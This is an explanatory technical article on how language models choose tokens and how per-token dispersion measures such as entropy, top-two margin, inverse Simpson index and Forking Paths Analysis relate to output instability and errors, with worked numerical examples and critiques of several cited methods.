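# Per-token sampling dispersion as a diagnostic of output instability in large language models

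## How a language model chooses each token

A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. Per-token dispersion measures how widely the probability is spread over the alternatives at a single step, and engineers and researchers use it as a diagnostic. A wide spread means the text could easily have continued differently. It may also indicate model uncertainty and perhaps an error, but how reliably it does so depends partly on how each token is chosen.

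### From text to probabilities

A token can be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). The prefix is the prompt plus all tokens generated so far. At each step, the software picks a token and adds it to the prefix, then runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The loop never revises earlier tokens, so a poor choice at step 5 is still part of the input at step 600.

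Given a prefix, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The full list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution.

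Some of these distributions put nearly all the probability on one token, while others are very flat. In Barolo's example, a model continuing "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with the rest scattered over thousands of other tokens. No single continuation is right here, so the flat distribution doesn't mean the model is unsure of the right one.

### Decoding

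Decoding is the step that picks one token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, which should give the same text on every run but often does not on real servers. For its September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The runs differed because of rounding. A computer's sums change very slightly when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the order depended on how many requests the server was handling at the time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change is enough to alter which one the model picks.

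Sampling draws a token at random, each with a chance equal to its probability. Each unlikely token is rarely drawn, but there are tens of thousands of them, so together they turn up often enough to derail a long text. Decoders therefore reshape the distribution before the draw. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) traced the source code of vLLM, a common engine for running open models, and found that it applies temperature, then top-k, then top-p before drawing a token.

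The temperature T divides every logit before the softmax. Because exp(z/T) equals exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, this is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and then renormalising (dividing by the new total so that the probabilities sum to 1). A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. A temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) gives the usual range of defaults as 0.6 to 1.0.

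Top-k and top-p are truncation rules. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens and discards the rest. Top-p keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps few tokens when the distribution is peaked and many when it is flat. After either cut, the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Scotland?" and, for simplicity, only four tokens could open the answer. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.50 for "The", 0.30 for "It", 0.15 for "Edinburgh" and 0.05 for "Scotland". (These numbers, and those in the table below, are invented.) The probabilities become 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01 at T = 0.5, and 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12 at T = 2. Temperature doesn't change the ranking, so top-k with k = 3 always removes "Scotland". The number of tokens that top-p keeps does depend on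 temperature. With p = 0.9, it keeps two at T = 0.5, three at T = 1 and all four at T = 2.

Whether an engine applies temperature before or after truncation can change which tokens survive. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, note that three widely used engines apply temperature first, while a fourth, llama.cpp, truncates first by default. With temperature first, the median number of tokens surviving top-p at 0.9 rose from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2, which is most of the vocabulary. With truncation first, the surviving set would not have grown. The order matters much less at ordinary temperatures. When La Rosa reversed it at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, accuracy changed by at most 4 points.

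Decoding settings alone can cause errors. La Rosa ran thirteen open models on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, and raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 with no truncation. Six models lost between 17 and 38 points of accuracy. The lost points came from outputs that ran to the length limit or never reached an answer, not from more frequent wrong answers. Error rates and dispersion figures therefore depend on the settings as well as the model, and dispersion can differ a good deal depending on whether it is computed before or after temperature and truncation are applied.

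### One answer in three steps

Let the decoder now sample at T = 1 with no truncation, and suppose it draws "It", then "is", then "Edinburgh".

| Step | Answer so far | Next-token distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | "The" 0.50, "It" 0.30, "Edinburgh" 0.15, "Scotland" 0.05 |
| 2 | It | "is" 0.97, "'s" 0.03 |
| 3 | It is | "Edinburgh" 0.94, "Glasgow" 0.05, "the" 0.01 |

The chance of this exact answer is the product of the probabilities of the three choices, 0.30 × 0.97 × 0.94, or about 0.27. So nearly three runs in four would produce different text, though most of them would still name Edinburgh.

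Step 1 is the most dispersed of the three by any usual measure, including token entropy, the most common one, but the token chosen there hardly affects whether the answer is correct. A run that opens with "The" will most likely continue "capital of Scotland is Edinburgh". Step 3 has little dispersion, but it is where this answer can go wrong. About one in twenty runs that reach "It is" will continue with "Glasgow". Top-p at 0.9 would remove "Glasgow" at step 3, because "Edinburgh" alone covers 0.94. This makes the output more reliable only because the right city has the higher probability. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same setting would make the wrong answer certain.

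### Dispersion, instability and error

The literature does not always distinguish between per-token dispersion, output instability and error. Per-token dispersion is a property of the next-token distribution at a single step, given one prefix. Output instability is a prompt's tendency to produce materially different outputs across repeated runs. Error is a mismatch between an output and the facts, or between a program and its specification. Establishing an error requires an answer key or a test, because the probabilities alone are not enough.

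Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, picture all the texts a model could write as a tree, with a branch for every possible token at every step. Dispersion describes the branches leaving a single point, while instability depends on where the branches end up. Adding up the dispersion along one sampled text therefore does not measure the prompt's instability, because the sum leaves out what would have happened on the branches not taken. Herbold and Lemmerich add that an analyst must decide which endings count as the same. For example, "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." and "It is Edinburgh." differ only in wording, while "Glasgow" is a different answer.

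A model's output can be stable but wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected cases in which a model's greedy answer was incorrect and fifteen further samples all repeated it in substance. Instability can also be harmless. For example, a model asked to write a function may use a loop on one run and recursion on the next, and both programs may pass every test.

### Counting errors and judging a warning signal

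For tasks with checkable answers, the usual measure of success is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimate. For each problem, draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

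averaged over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With ten answers of which two are correct, pass@1 is 0.2, and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The tempting shortcut of taking 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature also depended on the number of samples. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More varied samples are useful when there are many attempts but not when there is only one, so a change that lowers dispersion can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100.

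Dispersion is useful as a warning signal if wrong outputs tend to get higher scores than right ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a random wrong output scores higher than a random right one. If three right outputs have dispersion scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.9, the wrong output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong output with a right one. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

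AUROC depends only on how a score ranks answers, so it can be excellent even when the score's values are useless as probabilities. Calibration is how closely those values match the share of answers that are right. If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are right; if only 60 are, it is overconfident. A model that is right half the time and reports 99% confidence on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, because its confidence separates the two groups perfectly, but it is very badly calibrated. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC for roughly this reason, since models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale even where its order is informative.

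### Where the probabilities come from

A model learns its next-token distribution in training, which for many current models has three main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The second, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same method on a much smaller set of example questions paired with suitable responses.

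The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own answers, a program such as a unit test or a mathematics checker grades them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The developers of Mellum 2 used RLVR after fine-tuning because every prompt in that stage had an unambiguous automatic check, so they did not need to train a second model as a judge (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). In the basic version, described in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), the reward depends on whether the response is verifiably correct, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The check applies to the whole response, so it does not identify the step where a wrong answer went wrong.

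Each of these stages changes next-token distributions, so each can change dispersion at any step, whether or not an error was likely there. This leaves open whether high dispersion indicates errors, and whether a fall in dispersion after training means that errors fell too.

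## How dispersion at one step is measured

Researchers measure dispersion in at least six ways, and two measures can rank the same two steps in opposite order. A claim that dispersion predicts errors, or that training lowered it, therefore depends on the measure used.

### Measures of a single distribution

The most common measure is token entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. −ln p(v) is the surprisal of token v. It is 0 for a token with probability 1, 0.69 for one with probability 0.5, and 4.61 for one with probability 0.01. Entropy is the average surprisal of a random draw from the distribution. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and ln k when k tokens split the probability equally. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms in bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The same entropy can come from one likely alternative to the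 leading token or from many unlikely ones.

The top probability, p₁, is simpler, but it does not reflect how the remaining probability is divided. It is 0.6 whether the top token has one alternative at 0.4 or 400 alternatives at 0.001 each. The top-two margin, p₁ − p₂, distinguishes those two cases (0.2 against 0.599) but does not reflect how probability is divided below the second token. It is 0 both for two tokens at 0.5 each and for ten tokens at 0.1 each.

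The inverse Simpson index comes from ecology, where it measures the diversity of species:

N = 1 / Σ p(v)²

If k tokens share the probability equally, N equals k, so N serves as an effective number of tokens. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two independent draws from the same prefix pick the same token. Squaring makes small probabilities almost vanish, so N nearly ignores the distractor tail, the many unlikely and mostly unsuitable tokens at the bottom of the distribution. The formula has several names, including "participation ratio" in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026). Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, derive it from Rényi-2, a variant of entropy, and pair it with exp(H), another effective number, which gives the tail more weight.

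An engineer can also count the tokens that remain after truncation. With top-k the count is always k, so it can't measure dispersion, but with top-p it varies from step to step. The count doesn't show how evenly the probability is divided among the remaining tokens. At p = 0.9, two tokens remain whether their probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11 or 0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose distribution A gives one token a probability of 0.90 and ten others 0.01 each, while distribution B gives two tokens 0.75 and 0.25. The last two columns show the same distributions after the decoder applies a temperature of 0.5.

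| Measure | A | B | A at T = 0.5 | B at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (nats) | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.012 | 0.325 |
| exp(H) | 1.74 | 1.75 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Top probability | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Top-two margin | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| Inverse Simpson index | 1.23 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Tokens surviving top-p 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens surviving top-p 0.95 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

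A and B have almost the same entropy, but 83% of A's entropy comes from its ten unlikely tokens, whereas B has one likely alternative to its top token. B is clearly more dispersed by both the margin and the inverse Simpson index. The number of tokens that survive truncation is higher for B at p = 0.9 but higher for A at p = 0.95, so this measure partly reflects the choice of p.

Temperature changes the figures a great deal, even though the model stays the same. Halving it changes B's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers B's entropy from 0.562 to 0.325. A's entropy falls much further, to 0.012, because squaring the probabilities nearly eliminates the tail. Anyone comparing dispersion before and after training therefore has to use the same temperature and truncation both times, or compute everything from the raw distribution.

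None of these measures accounts for what the tokens mean, so B scores the same whether its two tokens are "Edinburgh" and "Glasgow" or "The" and "It". Wang and colleagues give a common case of high dispersion where the choice of token matters little. Across three models and three datasets, they found that next-token distributions are often split almost evenly among a small number of tokens, with a visible cluster at ten. Much of that cluster comes from the digits 0 to 9 in places such as random IDs, dates, timestamps and web addresses. An even split over ten digits has an entropy of 2.30 nats, four times that of A or B. To find these even splits, they divide the inverse Simpson index by exp(H). The ratio is 1 for an even split and lower when a tail contributes much of the entropy. It is 0.91 for B and 0.71 for A.

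### From single steps to a whole output

A warning about a whole answer needs one score, so the step-by-step values have to be combined. In the three-step answer "It is Edinburgh" from the previous section, the entropies are 1.14, 0.13 and 0.25 nats. Their mean is 0.51 and their maximum is 1.14. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) lists six such scores: the maximum entropy, the mean entropy, the mean entropy over the first 20 tokens, the lowest top probability, the mean top-two margin, and the mean surprisal of the tokens the model produced.

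Unlike the other five, mean surprisal depends on the token drawn at each step. For "It is Edinburgh" it is 0.43. If the last draw had been "Glasgow", with probability 0.05, the surprisal of that step would have risen from 0.06 to 3.00 and the mean to 1.41. The entropies would have stayed the same, because all three prefixes are unchanged.

Averaging entropy over a long output hides isolated spikes. If one decisive step in a 400-token program has an entropy of 1.5 nats and every other step has 0.05, the mean is 0.054, barely above the 0.050 it would be without the spike. In a 20-token answer, the same spike would raise the mean to 0.12. Most tokens in a long output are routine, such as closing brackets, the second halves of words and repeated variable names, and their low entropy pulls the mean towards zero regardless of the entropy at the few steps that matter.

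In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found that dispersion usually falls as a text goes on. Their experiments with substituted prefixes suggest that this is largely a general effect of models conditioning on their own output. A longer answer will therefore tend to have lower mean dispersion than a shorter one, even if the model's confidence in the content is no higher.

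*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues that a single wrong token can break a program, and that averaging over the full output dilutes the few tokens on which correctness depends. The paper therefore averages only the K highest entropies, with K = 5. It doesn't use the maximum alone because one spike may be harmless, like the choice between "The" and "It". This method gives 0.34 for both the 400-token program above and the 20-token answer. The choice of tokens to score also matters. When only the comments in programs were scored, higher entropy went with correct code more often than with wrong code.

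The maximum and the top-K mean tend to make long outputs look risky, whereas the mean over all steps tends to make them look safe. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a large spike, a 20-token output would contain at least one 18% of the time and a 400-token output 98% of the time. Comparing outputs of similar length avoids most of this bias.

Another problem with averaging the top probability is that the mean can be high even when the output as a whole is varied. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write hundreds of numbers in specified proportions. One task specified nine numbers, none to appear more than 20% of the time. Some models, including Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-v3, gave one number a probability near 1 at most steps, but the favoured number changed from step to step, and the finished lists came fairly close to the requested mix. The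 mean top probability was generally above 0.9 for these models because it measures how settled each choice was given the earlier numbers, rather than how varied the list is.

### The branching factor

The branching factor turns average entropy into a number of options. If H(output) is the entropy of the distribution over complete outputs and N is the output length in tokens, then

B = exp( H(output) / N )

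The branching factor B is defined so that a tree splitting evenly into B branches at each of N steps, with B^N endings, has the same total entropy as the model. A branching factor of 1.2 means that each step is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 1.2 equally likely tokens.

Computing H(output) exactly would require every possible text. The entropies at each step of a sampled text add up to H(output) on average, so a handful of samples can estimate it. "It is Edinburgh" on its own gives an estimate of exp(0.51), or 1.67. Yang and colleagues averaged over 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For long outputs they replaced entropy with mean surprisal, which takes less computation because it needs only the probability of the chosen token at each step. Mean surprisal and mean entropy converge as a text gets longer.

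By this measure, base Llama models were usually two to five times as dispersed as versions further trained to follow instructions. At the start of an output, the gap could reach tenfold, about 12 against 1.2. These figures were calculated after top-p sampling at 0.9 had removed much of the tail. Under that setting, distribution A would have a branching factor of exactly 1, and B would have 1.75. Yang and colleagues chose the setting to keep the base models' text coherent, but as a result their branching factors barely reflect how much probability lies on unlikely tokens.

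The branching factor is an average over a whole text, so it does not show where the choices fall. One step with a hundred equally likely options followed by nine certain steps gives 1.58, as do ten steps with 1.58 effective options each. The branching factor also does not show whether the branches lead to different answers.

### Estimating dispersion from samples

An analyst who cannot see the probabilities can sample the next token repeatedly and count how often each token appears. Every draw has to continue the same prefix, because a different prefix has a different next-token distribution. The simplest method is to put the observed frequencies into the entropy formula.

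This estimate is too low on average, since a small sample usually misses the unlikely tokens. A and B both have a true entropy of about 0.56 nats. Three draws give an average estimate of 0.18 nats for A and 0.36 for B, and ten draws give 0.31 and 0.51. The bias is worse for A because its spread comes from tokens that are rarely drawn. Two distributions with almost the same entropy can therefore give quite different estimates in a small sample.

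The effect can be large enough to hide a real difference. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compared the variety of words that groups of AI agents used over two months. In the month when the amount of text varied, the raw entropy of the word counts correlated with the amount of text at 0.94. The study therefore recomputed the entropy from equal numbers of words. Comparing two models, or two versions of one model, likewise requires the same number of draws from each. Even 64 samples may be too few to estimate the entropy of whole outputs. When Yang and colleagues estimated the entropy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to exam questions from 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples, the estimate was still rising at 64.

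The inverse Simpson index, 1/Σp², is comparatively easy to estimate. The share of pairs of draws that give the same token is an unbiased estimate of Σp², although its inverse can be erratic when there are few draws. The index is not very sensitive to the unlikely tokens in the tail of the distribution.

### Variance across separate generations

Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, proposed a method that looks like sampling at one step but breaks the shared-prefix rule. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement. Kumar generates n complete answers to a prompt, takes the log-probability of the chosen token at position t in each, and computes the variance:

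Var(t) = (1/n) Σ (ln pᵢ(t) − μ(t))²

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability of the token at position t in answer i, and μ(t) is the mean of the n log-probabilities. Kumar uses three answers and labels a token "hallucinated" if the variance exceeds 0.5.

The three answers share a prefix only until they first differ. Suppose they are "It is Edinburgh", "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "Edinburgh." At position 2, the method compares the probabilities of "is" after "It", "capital" after "The", and a full stop after "Edinburgh". These choices are unrelated. A high variance there shows that some were more predictable than others, which would be true of almost any three pieces of text.

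Even with a shared prefix, the variance would be an odd measure of dispersion. If three tokens are equally likely, the variance is 0 whichever tokens the runs draw, although the entropy is 1.10 nats. Three draws from B can reach a variance of at most 0.27, so B would never trigger the label. A would trigger it 27% of the time, whenever one or two of the three draws landed in the tail. When three draws produce two distinct tokens, they trigger the label only if one token is at least about 4.5 times as likely as the other.

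Kumar tested three models on 100 unanswerable questions and reported "hallucination rates" of 72.4% for GPT-Neo 125M, 64.8% for Falcon 1B and 26.8% for Mistral 7B. Each rate is the share of tokens above the 0.5 threshold. The rates are not based on labelled errors, so they cannot show that the method detects hallucinations or that the largest model hallucinates less.

The comparison between models has other problems. GPT-Neo and Falcon each contributed 4,000 tokens, or 40 per question, while Mistral contributed 2,396, or about 24. Kumar notes that variance typically increases after position 10, so shorter answers alone would lower Mistral's rate. Kumar also describes only Mistral as instruction-tuned. Finally, the paper reports a rate of about 60% for Mistral with a single sample, which is impossible under its own formula because the variance of one number is 0.

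A sound way to measure per-token dispersion would be to hold one answer fixed and, at each position, either compute the entropy of the next-token distribution or resample the next token from the same prefix.

### When an interface hides the tail

Anyone who runs an open model can read its full next-token distribution, but commercial interfaces have at best returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 per step in late 2025, and that entropies computed from these are probably slightly too low.

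There are two usual ways to deal with the missing tokens. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) adds up −p ln p over the visible tokens and leaves the rest out. *HALT* (2026) first rescales the visible probabilities so that they sum to 1. If an interface showed only the top five tokens of distribution A, the first method would give 0.28 nats and the second 0.23, compared with the true value of 0.555. Both methods would give the correct value for B, which has only two tokens.

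*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) and *Entropic-Time Inference* (2026) both bound the missing entropy by assuming the worst case, in which the leftover probability is spread evenly over all the remaining tokens. With leftover probability Q and M remaining tokens, the hidden tail contributes at most Q ln(M/Q) nats. *HALT* found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across twelve models. For a vocabulary of about 100,000, the bound is 0.73 nats when 5% is missing and 0.05 nats when 0.3% is missing. The larger bound exceeds the total entropy of either A or B.

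Real tails are less even than that, and the loss seems small in practice. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 entropy and full entropy. This is good evidence that 20 tokens are enough to rank steps by dispersion. It is weaker evidence about absolute values, since a correlation can be nearly perfect even if every estimate is 10% too low. It also provides little evidence about how the tail changes in training, because a change confined to the tail may never appear among the top 20 tokens.

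A larger practical problem in 2026 is that newer models may not return log-probabilities. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support differs between models, especially newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users of the GPT-5 series reported the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer obtained log-probabilities with the reasoning effort set to "none", but received an empty list when requesting output in a fixed JSON format. OpenAI lists a "none" setting for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, so if the old restriction still applies, Terra might return log-probabilities and Sol will not.

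Google also appears to have removed log-probabilities from some newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. In 2026 a developer reported that the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had begun to reject requests for log-probabilities with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model" (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). Another user, J_Kvt, found that the feature was missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash but worked on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A monitor built on log-probabilities may therefore stop working when its owner upgrades the model, although forum reports are weak evidence for a general rule and providers can restore a feature at any time. Repeated sampling remains possible if the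 interface can continue a partial answer from a fixed prefix.

### Near-ties under greedy decoding

Greedy decoding does not remove instability. Thinking Machines got 80 different texts from 1,000 greedy runs, and the most common text appeared only 78 times.

The outputs differed because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order changed with the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Thinking Machines ruled out a popular explanation, that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in random order, for ordinary text generation by showing that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical bits every time. With routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test, generation took 42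 seconds with an improved version of these routines and 26 seconds with the standard ones.

Whether rounding can change the chosen token depends on the logit gap, which is the top token's logit minus the runner-up's and equals ln(p₁/p₂). According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), the top token changes only if rounding raises another token's logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. Entropy is a poor guide to this gap. A distribution with one token at 0.30 and 70 tokens at 0.01 has an entropy of 3.6 nats, but its logit gap of 3.4 is far too wide for ordinary rounding to reverse. A distribution with two tokens at 0.5 has an entropy of only 0.69 nats and no gap. The top-two margin, p₁ − p₂, can also be small without a near-tie. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only 0.01 but have a logit gap of 0.69.

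Two studies found similarly narrow gaps where outputs diverged. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared greedy outputs from different types of graphics processor running in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. At the first token that differed, the median gap was 0.125 nats, equivalent to a 53–47 split between two tokens. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so this is the smallest nonzero gap the format can represent between logits of that size. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) studied rounding noise from speculative decoding, a speed-up in which a model checks several drafted tokens at once. Exact ties accounted for 39.2% of the places where outputs diverged but only 1.5% of all positions. The widest gap at any divergence was 0.375.

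Higher numerical precision removes most of the divergence between greedy decoding runs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved mathematics problems with greedy decoding under different hardware and batch configurations. More than 90% of its outputs diverged in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

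Training can also make near-ties rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, added a penalty for narrow logit gaps during fine-tuning. On school mathematics problems, the divergence rate fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, depending on the strength of the penalty.

Repeated greedy runs are no substitute for measuring dispersion, because how often each token appears does not show the probability the model gave it. At token 103 of the Feynman text, 992 runs produced one token and 8 produced another, but the model gave the two almost equal probabilities, which is why rounding could reverse their order. The uneven count reflects how often the server's load changed the result. It also doesn't measure how much the choice mattered. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identical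 text from stable meaning. At this step the text differs, but both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true because Queens is part of New York City.

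## When a different word leads to a different answer

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "Who is the current British head of state?" A model that works through it in writing may begin "The current year is" and continue with either "2021" or "2024". After "2021" it will probably name Queen Elizabeth, and after "2024" King Charles. A few tokens earlier, the model may have been just as evenly split between "current" and "present", but that choice doesn't change the answer.

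As an invented example, suppose the probability at both steps is split 0.6 to 0.4 between two tokens. Token entropy is then 0.67 nats at both steps, and the difference between them appears only in the final answers.

| Token chosen | Probability | Ends in "King Charles" | Ends in "Queen Elizabeth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "current" | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| "present" | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| "2024" | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
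| "2021" | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each row shows an outcome distribution, which is the spread of final answers over many continuations of one prefix. Choosing between "current" and "present" does not change this distribution, but the choice of year nearly determines the final answer. The year is therefore a forking token, a token that greatly changes the outcome distribution when replaced with a probable alternative.

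The entropy of a step limits how much the choice of token can matter on average, because the token can't carry more information about the final answer than that entropy. In the example, the year carries 0.42 nats of a possible 0.67, and "current" carries none. So a step with almost no dispersion contributes little to output instability, but a step with high dispersion may contribute a lot or nothing.

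### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues developed a way to estimate the outcome distribution at every position in a text, which they call Forking Paths Analysis. It has four steps:

1. Decode one answer greedily. This answer is the base path. Record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position.
2. At each position, take up to ten of the likeliest tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%. Append each one to the base path up to that point and sample 30 continuations, each running to the end of the answer.
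3. Use a second model to extract the final answer from every continuation.
4. Work out the outcome distribution for each token. Then average these distributions across the tokens at that position, weighting each by the token's probability.

If o(t, w) is the outcome distribution after choosing token w at position t, the last step gives

o(t) = Σ p(w) o(t, w)

Bigelow and colleagues also weight each sampled continuation by its probability. Taken literally, this counts likely continuations twice, because they already appear more often in the sample. With long continuations, one or two of the 30 could have most of the weight, making the estimate much noisier than one would expect from 30 samples. Giving each of the 30 answers equal weight avoids the problem.

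To test whether the outcome distribution changes abruptly, the method first measures how far the distribution at each position is from the one at the start of the answer. A change-point model then fits this series of distances with straight segments, allowing a jump between one segment and the next. Bigelow and colleagues accept a jump when the evidence for at least one is more than 9 times the evidence for none. The test can miss a fork, for example when the likely answer switches from B to C but both distributions are equally far from the starting one, because the series then stays flat.

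The change-point test follows the base path, so it can also miss a side branch that would have led to a different outcome. To catch these branches, the method uses survival analysis, a technique from medical statistics for estimating how long patients live. The hazard h(t) is the total probability, at position t, of tokens whose outcome distribution differs from that of the base path's token by more than a set distance. The main results use a distance of 0.6, which with two possible answers means a shift of about 42 percentage points from one to the other.

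The standard survival formula multiplies the chances of avoiding the hazard at each position:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The preprint gives survival as 1 minus the product of the hazards, but the standard formula is the product of (1 − hazard) over all positions. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because the printed formula can't have produced the paper's results. Its value can never fall as the text goes on, but the paper's survival curves fall to averages between 0.13 and 0.33. With a hazard of 2% at each of 100 positions, the standard formula gives a survival of 0.13, while the printed one gives almost exactly 1.

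Under the survival formula, if 30 steps each have a 5% chance of producing a token that changes the outcome, only 21% of runs avoid such a token at every step. An output can therefore be unstable even if no single step looks particularly uncertain.

### Forks in GPT-3.5

The figures below come from the 2024 experiments on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Bigelow and colleagues analysed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

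| Task | What the model had to do | Outputs with a change point | Average survival to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | School mathematics | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
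| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

With 30 questions, a figure of 63% has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the gap between LastLetter and CoinFlip is real, but the order of the tasks in the middle is not reliable. The two tests also gave conflicting results, since CoinFlip had no change points and LastLetter had the most, yet CoinFlip had the lower average survival. The answer on CoinFlip never shifted abruptly along the base path, but the model could still have drawn tokens that would have changed it.

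The clearest case is a HotpotQA question that depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome for the first 33 tokens of the base path, with a share of roughly 40%. At token 34 the base path named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and nearly every continuation after that ended in Mia Sara. If the token had been "Robin", the outcome distribution would have been completely different. The model later also falsely stated that Mia Sara had appeared in the film in question, but the final answer was already settled by then. The probabilities of the last few tokens alone would have shown almost complete confidence in a wrong answer.

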